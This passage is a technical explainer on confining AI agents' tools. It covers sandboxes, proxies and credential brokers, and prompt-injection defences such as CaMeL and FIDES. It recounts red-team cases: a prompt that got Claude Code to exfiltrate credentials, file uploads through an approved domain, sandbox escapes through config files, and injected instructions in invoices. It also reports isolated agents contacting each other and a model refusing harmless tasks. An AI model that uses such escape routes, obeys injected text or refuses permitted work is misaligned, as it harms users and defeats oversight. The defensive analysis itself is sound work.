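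A refusal also needs a clear scope. One of their interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. If the illustrator refuses to let a tool email a contract to a stranger, the host should be able to record whether the illustrator objects to that address or to sharing the contract at all.

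## How is a tool's code confined on the machine where it runs?

Policies and approvals apply to tool calls, which the host can inspect before anything happens, but they don't control what a tool's code does once it is running. The local version of the invoice firm's server runs with the same access to the computer as the illustrator, and Zhou and colleagues place such a server inside the same trust boundary as the host. The server's code could read the tax returns or edit other programs' settings without either action appearing as a tool call.

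*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that every MCP server run in a container or virtual machine and inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host machine. Claude Code, however, starts local MCP servers with the user's full access, according to Anthropic.

### From a restricted process to a virtual machine

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The main forms of confinement differ in how much of the machine's own kernel the tool's code can still reach.

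The lightest form of confinement leaves the tool as an ordinary process and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, a program such as bubblewrap can start the tool with a limited view of the files, and a filter can block selected system calls. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework serves the same purpose. The tool still deals directly with the machine's kernel, so an attacker needs either a gap in the rules or a bug in the kernel to escape. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox of this kind for agents' code, designed to start in under 10 milliseconds and without administrator rights.

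A container gives the tool its own view of the files, the running processes and the network. It shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a single kernel bug can expose every container there. The protection also depends heavily on the settings. The example in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* removes special privileges, makes the container's own files read-only, cuts the network connection, and limits memory and the number of processes. Connecting a user's whole home folder to the container would undo most of that protection.

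gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the machine's real kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic reports almost no slowdown for pure calculation, but says that simple system calls take about twice as long and that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports smaller overheads of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% for reading files from start to finish.

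A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel must also break either the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or the code that imitates its devices to compromise the computer. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for microVMs, omits most of the imitated devices to leave less to attack. Anthropic gives a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds, while *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs each job in its own microVM, gives one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Anthropic also warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor.

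WebAssembly is a portable format for programs, which a separate runtime executes. A program starts with no access to files or environment variables, and whoever runs it has to grant each one through WASI, a standard set of interfaces. An attacker must exploit a flaw in the runtime or misuse access the program has been granted. The main drawback is compatibility, because someone has to compile the tool for WebAssembly or write an adapter.

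The table compares the five. The start-up times for containers, gVisor and WebAssembly are rough and come from a blog comparison, *Agent Runtime Isolation*.

| Form | Shared with the computer | What an attacker must break | Start-up | Main cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel | The rules or the kernel | Under 10 ms (a design goal) | Very small |
| Container | The kernel | The settings or the kernel | 10–50 ms | Small |
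| Container with gVisor | Limited access to the kernel | gVisor, then the kernel | About 100 ms | Slow file operations |
| MicroVM | The hardware | The hypervisor or device code | About 125 ms or more | A second operating system to maintain |
| WebAssembly | The runtime | The runtime | Under 1 ms | Tools need compiling or an adapter |

Start-up time often matters less than it seems. A server that the host starts once in the morning incurs the delay only once. Starting a new microVM for every call would add 125 milliseconds, which is 4% to 25% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that *Caging the Agents* gives for a model's response. The delay matters more for short programs. For the 50-millisecond Python program that *Sandlock* uses as an example, starting the microVM would take two and a half times as long as running the program.

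### Why files and network both need limits

A sandbox has to limit both which files the firm's code can change and how it uses the network. If the sandbox limits only file changes, the code could still read a tax return and send it to a stranger. If it limits only the network, the code could change a file that runs whenever the illustrator opens a terminal. The next time the illustrator opened one, the attacker's commands would run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

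In February 2026, Anthropic tested what happens without such limits. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary-looking set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file with the user's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse. A sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the connection would have stopped the leak regardless of who wrote the prompt.

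### How an outbound proxy works

A confined tool may still need the internet, for example to look up exchange rates. The usual solution is an outbound proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code inside it. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, the process goes like this:

1. The sandbox removes every direct route to the network. The only connection left leads to the proxy.
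2. The command asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, such as `rates.example.com`.
3. The proxy compares the name with its lists of permitted and forbidden domains.
4. It looks up the address behind the name. If the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own computer, the proxy refuses unless the user has permitted that address.
5. If the name passes both checks, the proxy passes the traffic along, normally without decrypting it.

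The method breaks programs that ignore the proxy settings, including many database clients, because they can't connect even to a permitted host. Users may respond by running those programs outside the sandbox, with no limits on file or network access.

The proxy also relies on the hostname it receives. It doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so code inside the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one behind the same service. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the user has to make every program in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Proxies also have bugs. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports that the security company AIR found a certificate-handling flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The flaw let an agent send data outside the approved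 destinations.

### What a permitted domain permits

A filter can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to contact `api.anthropic.com`, so its proxy allowed that domain. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

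Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list grants everything a program can do at that domain. If $A$ is the list of permitted domains and $F(d)$ is the set of operations available at domain $d$, a confined program can use

$$\bigcup_{d \in A} F(d)$$

Even a short list of allowed domains can therefore permit a lot if one of them accepts file uploads from anyone. Anthropic fixed the leak by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy had to run there because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program.

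A list of allowed domains probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either. The package had to contact Postmark to send email, and it added the extra recipient to emails that were already going through Postmark.

### Using a key without holding it

Some tools need a password or key, which a credential broker lets them use without containing it. *Tracekit Box* gives the program inside the microVM a meaningless placeholder, so an attacker who copies everything there doesn't get the real key. A proxy outside the microVM replaces the placeholder with the key in the program's requests, but only in one part of each request and only for exact hosts. In the traffic it reads, the proxy blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else and removes the key from any reply.

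Claude Code offers a similar feature, which Anthropic calls masking. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder with the real key. If it isn't set up to do so, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real key doesn't leak. Claude Code takes masking rules only from the user's settings, an administrator or the command that starts the session. Otherwise, a stranger's project could make the proxy send the real key to the stranger's server.

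Unless the user names the hosts that should receive a key, the proxy supplies it to every permitted domain. By default, a rule that masks part of a file also leaves the whole file readable if its search pattern matches nothing. On macOS, the sandbox blocks credential files instead of masking them, so tools that log in with such a file stop working.

A separate tool can sometimes provide the same protection more easily. A server outside the sandbox can accept a narrow request, such as "fetch this project", log in with its own key and return the result. This avoids decrypting traffic, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

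With either method, the confined program can't steal the key but can still make requests that use it. If the broker adds an accounting password to every request for the accounting service, the program can delete a year's records without learning the password. The broker should therefore also check the operation in each request, or use a key that allows only a few operations.

### A sandbox for the invoice reader

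The illustrator's `read_invoice` needs very little access. It receives the invoice in the `document` argument and returns the result to the host over the connection between them. The server has to read its own program files but none of the illustrator's files, and it needs no network. A restricted process with those limits would add little overhead and would stop a hostile firm from reading the tax returns or sending itself the invoices. A microVM would also protect against a kernel bug, but that seems a smaller danger here than a mistake in the rules.

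Confinement is harder if the firm's software has to download templates for new suppliers' invoices. The illustrator would have to permit the firm's domain, and the firm could collect invoices through the same connection, although the sandbox would still keep the rest of the disk private. To protect the invoices, the host could let the software download templates first, then cut the connection before passing it any documents. The host would also have to start a fresh copy of the software for each batch, so that no data from one batch remained during the next download.

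None of this helps with the remote version, whose code runs on the firm's own computers. A sandbox around `read_invoice` also doesn't stop the model from causing harm through permitted tools, such as by sending a file with `send_mail`.

### The sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex

Both of these coding agents have sandboxes, but their defaults differ.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | Off until the user turns it on | On |
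| Writing files | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | Typically the current workspace |
| Network | No domains permitted at first | Off |
| On Windows | Only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment | Restricted account rights |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs those commands start. Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers also run outside it, so turning on the sandbox does not confine a user-added tool. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the user forbids it.

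Two fallbacks weaken the boundary. If the sandbox can't start, such as when a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, or a classifier does in auto mode, but a standing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. Both fallbacks can be turned off in settings, and a company can enforce those settings for all its developers.

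To confine added tools as well, a user can run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine, or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that the runtime can also wrap a single MCP server, which is what the illustrator's `read_invoice` would need. The runtime is still a research preview. On Linux, it identifies the configuration files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect those in a project that the agent downloads later.

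Codex uses the same systems for macOS and Linux, plus Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts file access, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Users can allow network access in general or turn on a proxy with rules for each domain, and they can make particular files unreadable. Two configuration folders stay read-only even inside folders where Codex may write, according to Mintlify, a documentation site.

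OpenAI restricts internet access for its own staff's agents. The company's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The network rules in OpenAI's documentation cover the scripts and programs that Codex's commands start. They may not cover an MCP server, which the host starts, rather than a Codex command.

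### Why Anthropic moved local servers out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork once came close to what *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends. It ran in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop and could access only the folder the user had chosen, while credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Local MCP servers originally ran in the virtual machine too, but Anthropic later moved them out, and they now run like any other program the user installs.

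Anthropic's reasons are that servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit, that updates to the machine broke software they depended on, and that some of them needed to work with other programs on the computer, such as a database. The last reason is the strongest, since a server that manages a local database is useless if it can't reach the database. But it applies only to some servers, and not to `read_invoice`. A product could confine local servers by default and let the user release those that need more.

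Anthropic's comparison of MCP servers with other installed software is also only partly right. Text from a stranger can influence the arguments that a model sends to an MCP server, whereas a person chooses what to type into a spreadsheet program. Outsiders can therefore reach a server that is flawed but not malicious more easily than they can reach most desktop programs.

Companies that tried Cowork did run into the auditing problem, complaining that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic responded by providing an event log that administrators can retrieve afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

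### Running a stranger's tool to see what it reveals

A sandbox can also be used to test a tool before anyone adopts it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, since renamed SandScope, that runs MCP tools in this way. The scanner plants unique marker strings in environment variables, files and call arguments. It then calls the tool and searches for those markers in the text that a model would read. If a marker from a file turns up in a result, the tool has passed on that file's contents.

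Tools that can run as WebAssembly get only the variables and the folder that the scanner grants them. The scanner runs other servers in their normal form, without that containment, and Tan and colleagues recommend putting those inside Docker or bubblewrap. Half of the 30 programs in their controlled test and most of the real servers had to run in their normal form.

On the 30 programs, whose correct results the researchers knew in advance, the scanner found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms. It missed two programs that imitated malware contacting its controller, because their output showed no trace of the contact. It also recognised markers in several simple encodings, but it can't recognise them in encrypted, compressed or summarised text.

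The scanner had more trouble with real servers. It completed a basic run of only 35 of 100 popular MCP projects from GitHub, mostly because the others failed to build or start. Tan and colleagues then tried more varied calls to the tools in those 35 projects. They got 33 to run again, and in 12 of those, a marker reached text that the model would see.

Not all of those 12 are vulnerable. One server returned a secret-like value from its environment, which is worrying, but another merely repeated an invalid project name in an error message. Comparing stated and observed network use may be more useful to someone choosing a tool. Four of the 33 projects showed signs of network activity that their tool descriptions didn't suggest, and in one case the monitor recorded blocked connections to an outside host.

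A test like this could show the illustrator that `read_invoice` returns text from a file it didn't need to open. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that the tool is safe, since the code might behave differently with real invoices or after the next update.

### Files that trusted programs obey

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways past the boundaries of four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of activity. In almost every case, the agent could write a file that it was allowed to write and that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later act on, so it didn't need to break the sandbox itself.

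| Product | Boundary that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a Python interpreter that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules protected the data of Git, a version-control program, by folder name, but Git accepts other names | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
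| Codex | A list of safe commands checked a command's name but not its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Agents could reach Docker's control connection, which can start programs outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The macOS rules allowed anything not specifically forbidden | Google lowered the severity |

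The common condition is simple. If $W$ is the set of files that confined code can write and $T$ is the set of files that programs outside will run or obey, the boundary holds only if

$$W \cap T = \varnothing$$

This is hard on developers' computers because a software project contains many files that specify what editors and other programs should run. $T$ also grows whenever the user installs an extension. Claude Code protects a long list of such files, even inside folders where commands may write, and users can't exempt individual ones. This helps, but the Cursor flaw with Git shows that a list of names can miss a file that does the same job under another name.

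Claude Code has had a related weakness in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, the program read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands. Anthropic fixed this by making the program ignore such files until the user trusts the folder.

Google considered its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because the user must first trust a project that contains hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch the flaws. The need for that trust may justify a lower severity rating, but it is a weak reason to leave them unpatched. Developers often open other people's projects, and a sandbox is meant to protect them when they trust one they shouldn't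 have.

Cohen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox can still keep such an agent from reading a key or opening a connection directly. Their practical advice is better. They recommend forbidding everything by default, asking the user before an agent changes a file that can start a program, and putting helper programs under the same limits as the agent.

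Isolation can also fail between agents. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had communicated with one another and reached outside systems.

A stronger kernel boundary alone wouldn't have prevented the Cursor flaws or the leak through Cowork's approved domain, because the attacks used files and connections that the rules allowed. Tightening those rules would remove some of a coding agent's automation, but it would barely limit the illustrator's invoice reader, because the server can return its result to the host without writing any files.

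## How can the output of one tool be kept from steering another?

A sandbox can stop the invoice firm's code from opening a tax return, but it has to let the tool's result out. That result goes into the model's context, which already contains the output of `search_mail` and every tool definition. Gaire and colleagues observe that in many MCP systems, data and executable instructions share this space without strong isolation. A sentence in a supplier's invoice can therefore influence a call to `send_mail`, even though the two tools' programs never exchange data.

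Training a model to ignore such sentences makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't prevent all of them, and rules on arguments don't account for where an argument came from. A host can also control which text reaches the model that chooses the calls, and track the origin of every value.

### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) borrows an idea from web browsers, which run different sites in separate processes. Each app, meaning one provider's tools and their descriptions, runs in a "spoke" with its own process, memory and instance of the language model. A trusted hub connects the spokes to the user and to each other.

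Suppose the illustrator's mail and file tools were separate apps, and the illustrator asked the assistant to email a contract to a client:

1. The hub's own model reads the request and the app descriptions. It plans to use the mail app, with help from the file app.
2. The hub starts the mail spoke and passes it the request, plus any stored data that the illustrator agrees to share.
3. The mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It can't contact the file spoke, so it requests the function from the hub, which replies with the required message format.
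4. Ordinary code checks the format of the mail spoke's message. The hub shows the illustrator a permission dialog, with a warning if its original plan didn't include this step.
5. The file spoke fetches the contract, and the result returns through the hub, again with the illustrator's consent.

The programs that pass the messages contain no language model, so hidden instructions have no effect on them. In one demonstration, a malicious ride-sharing app contained an instruction to add $10 to a rival's fares. The attack worked when both apps shared a model but failed in IsolateGPT, where the instruction reached only the malicious app's own model.

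Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks on GPT-4, using an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning. The success rate then depends on how many users would click "allow". Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, though an explicit warning might make users more careful. Because every case was an attack, the test doesn't measure how often harmless requests trigger a warning.

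IsolateGPT completed as many ordinary tasks as the version without isolation, but took longer. Tasks with one app took 39 seconds on average instead of 32, and tasks with several apps took 65 instead of 30. These times don't include how long users would take to decide on permissions, because the researchers granted them automatically. On a sample of the tasks, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. The prototype started every spoke afresh for each request, so a finished product could probably be faster.

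Wu and colleagues don't try to stop attacks within a single app, and the illustrator's `search_mail` and `send_mail` would naturally belong to the same one. A hidden instruction in an invoice could get the mail spoke to forward private messages, and only the confirmation before sending could stop it. The tax return would be safer, because the mail spoke can't fetch a file without going through the hub.

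### One model acts and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) separates text by trust instead of by app. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller between them, which is an ordinary program, stores the untrusted text and gives the privileged model only names for it.

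If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes one, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, without having read the email or the summary.

The controller can make an exception for answers it can check, such as a choice from a fixed list. Willison describes a related pattern in which an agent must send this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, depending on whether the file is relevant. An instruction hidden in a file could change the answer and get the wrong file sent to accounting, but it couldn't add a recipient.

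Willison offered no measurements. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. An attacker could also get the quarantined model to write a message that persuades the user to copy private data to a website.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another weakness in 2025. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An instruction hidden there can make that model return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

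### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool returns data.
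2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and keeps track of which values came from which others.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments. The host can block a call that fails or refer it to the user.

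CaMeL's "capabilities" are these tags, not access tokens like Hardy's.

The quarantined model's task is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer might be good enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the contents of the user's mail.

### Labels in symbols

CaMeL's tags are an example of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go or what it may influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give a formal account of it for AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

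In simplified notation, each value *v* has a label

$$\ell(v) = (i, S)$$

where *i* is either *T* (trusted) or *U* (untrusted), and *S* is the set of people allowed to read the value. When a program combines two values, it combines their labels:

$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\; S_1 \cap S_2), \qquad T < U$$

One untrusted part therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If a value *y* depends on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

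$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

The same rule applies to text a model writes. FIDES labels a model's answer as though it depended on everything in the model's input, because it is hard to tell which parts the model used.

Before a tool call, let $i_0$ be the trust label of the decision to make the call, and let $(i_j, S_j)$ be the label of argument *j*. If the call would send data to a set of recipients *R*, a strict policy allows it only when

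$$i_0 = i_1 = \dots = i_n = T \quad\text{and}\quad R \subseteq S_j \ \text{for every } j$$

The trust condition prevents strangers from influencing an important action, and the reader condition prevents private data from reaching the wrong people. Policies can be less strict, for example by allowing untrusted text in an email's body as long as the recipient and the decision to send it are trusted.

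In FIDES, the model chooses one call at a time, like an ordinary agent, without a complete program at the start, so its context needs a label too. If the model read an untrusted email, every later decision would become untrusted. FIDES therefore substitutes a variable name for any value that would lower the context's trust. The model can still read the trusted parts of a result, and it can use a quarantined model for the rest.

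Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to unauthorized people. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the illustrator's bank balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would rule out most outward-facing calls once the agent had read anything secret.

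### The illustrator's request in CaMeL

Suppose the illustrator asks the assistant to enter December's invoices in the ledger and send the ledger to the accountant, whose address is in the accountant's last email. CaMeL's privileged model might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```text
1  mails = search_mail("invoice", since="2026-12-01")
2  for mail in mails:
3      fields = read_invoice(document=mail.attachment)
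4      write_file("accounts/ledger.csv", fields, mode="append")
5  ledger = read_file("accounts/ledger.csv")
6  last = search_mail("accountant", limit=1)
7  address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", last, Email)
8  send_mail(to=address, attachment=ledger)
```

An attacker has broken into a supplier's mailbox and sent two messages from it. One is an invoice with a hidden instruction to email out the tax returns. The other claims to come from the accountant and gives a new address.

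| Line | What the interpreter finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search terms come from the illustrator's request | Runs, and labels the messages untrusted |
| 3 | The invoice firm isn't a permitted reader of the illustrator's mail | Runs only if a rule releases suppliers' attachments to the firm |
| 4 | The file path is trusted but the invoice fields aren't | Runs if the policy accepts untrusted entries in the ledger |
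| 5 | The ledger now contains untrusted entries | Runs |
| 6 | The search term comes from the request | Runs, and returns the attacker's message |
| 7 | The address comes from an untrusted message | Runs, and labels the address untrusted |
| 8 | The recipient is untrusted and isn't a permitted reader of the ledger | Blocked, or referred to the illustrator |

The instruction to email the tax returns has no effect, because the privileged model never reads it and no line of the program opens those files. The false address gets as far as line 8, and with the dual-model pattern alone, the system would have sent the ledger to the attacker.

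Line 3 also fixes a weakness of rules on arguments, which could not distinguish an invoice from a private letter in the `document` argument. Here the letter's source and permitted readers differ from the invoice's, so the interpreter can block the letter from being sent to the firm.

But CaMeL would also stop the accountant's real address at line 8, because that address comes from an email too. The illustrator would have to approve it, type it into the request or keep it in an address book that the host trusts. Somebody would also have to write a rule that lets the accountant read the ledger, because the combining rule for reader labels gives the ledger the restrictions on every invoice in it.

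### What AgentDojo measures

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has become a common way to compare such defences. The benchmark launched with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings. Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the injected text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money moved.

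Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows successful injections, excluding cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. It also shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 41.9% |
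| Agent that can pass on tool results but not read them | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate was 8 points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks. This compares two secure designs fairly, but a user switching from an unprotected agent would see the completion rate fall by 34 points. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better, raising FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks also grew to 16 points. Each question to the quarantined model adds a step, which takes more time and tokens.

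The zeros should be read with some caution. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly. A real host has to decide which fields are dangerous without knowing the attacks. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks also succeeded against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded these, for example because an attack had only changed some text without redirecting the agent or leaking private data.

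In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks, without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Its policies blocked at least 17 harmless tasks, and at least 22 failed because the model's program didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner should help with the failed programs, but the blocked tasks would need looser policies or a user to approve the calls.

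### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it. In the illustrator's case, it blocks the call at line 8, after the assistant has changed the ledger and paid for several model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find such problems before line 1 runs.

CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite map of every path it could take, and marks which values are trusted at each point. A model checker, which is a program that examines all the paths, then tests rules such as

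$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call send\_mail} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where **AG** means "on every path, at every step". If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and revises the program. It could, for example, ask the illustrator for the accountant's address at the start.

This covered 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses in AgentDojo. The others depend at least partly on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check those policies then. CaMeLoT also handles loops conservatively and may reject some safe programs.

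CaMeLoT's rules can cover the order of steps as well as single calls. In a simulated security centre, one rule required any incident ticket the agent opened to be resolved or passed to specialists later. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs in that test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often a real agent would need it.

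### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products now have an orchestrator that hands parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail in this set-up even when every agent runs CaMeL.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator treated the result as untrusted and never showed it to its privileged model, but then included the summary in a message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a call to `send_email`.

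The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that output has to be passed in the variables, with its labels attached.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so only the separation of plan and data provided protection. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

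| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

They measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional work. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 points on average and less than one point for those two. (Fable 5's scores on the AgentDojo tasks are harder to interpret, because it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting looked like an attack test.)

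On these numbers, using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would sacrifice a substantial share of completed tasks to stop attacks that already fail. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 also looked robust until Gray Swan built a stronger attacker. The main reason to accept the lost tasks is that CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is, and the case for it is stronger if the loss keeps shrinking as models improve.

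This result also matters for user-added tools, because a tool may itself contain an agent. If the invoice firm's server uses a language model to read documents, an instruction in an invoice could redirect that model. The illustrator's host can label the server's answer as untrusted, but it can't make the firm's server separate instructions from data.

### A false fact with a correct label

Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. If a supplier's hacked account sends an invoice for twice the agreed price, the amount reaches the ledger correctly labeled "untrusted". An attacker can also cause the quarantined model to make mistakes. Costa and colleagues describe an email with instructions that make the model write an empty summary.

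They suggest a stricter policy that requires the arguments to be trusted too. This would work for a bank transfer to a saved payee, where the user can supply the account number and the amount, but for the ledger it would block every invoice, since they all come from outside.

The user can be misled without any tool call. If the assistant reports that a supplier has new bank details, the illustrator may pay the wrong account by hand. A host could use its labels to show that this information came from an email, which might prompt the illustrator to phone the supplier.

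### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before any data arrives, but some tasks can't be planned before then. For example, a programmer usually has to read an error message before deciding what to fix. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as depending on the data in this way, compared with about 43% of the messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

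CaMeL's programs can contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, draft an apology; otherwise, only record it". Untrusted data can determine which branch runs but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the guarantee, but it can still cause harm if one of the branches is dangerous. For example, if a program deletes every message the quarantined model classifies as spam, an attacker could influence which messages it deletes.

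FIDES can let its planning model read a restricted answer from the quarantined model, such as yes or no. A single yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. But *n* such answers can lead to as many as

$$2^n$$

different outcomes, and a long task may need many of them. The limit therefore works best when a task needs only a few decisions. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test, so the scores above don't include any benefit from them.

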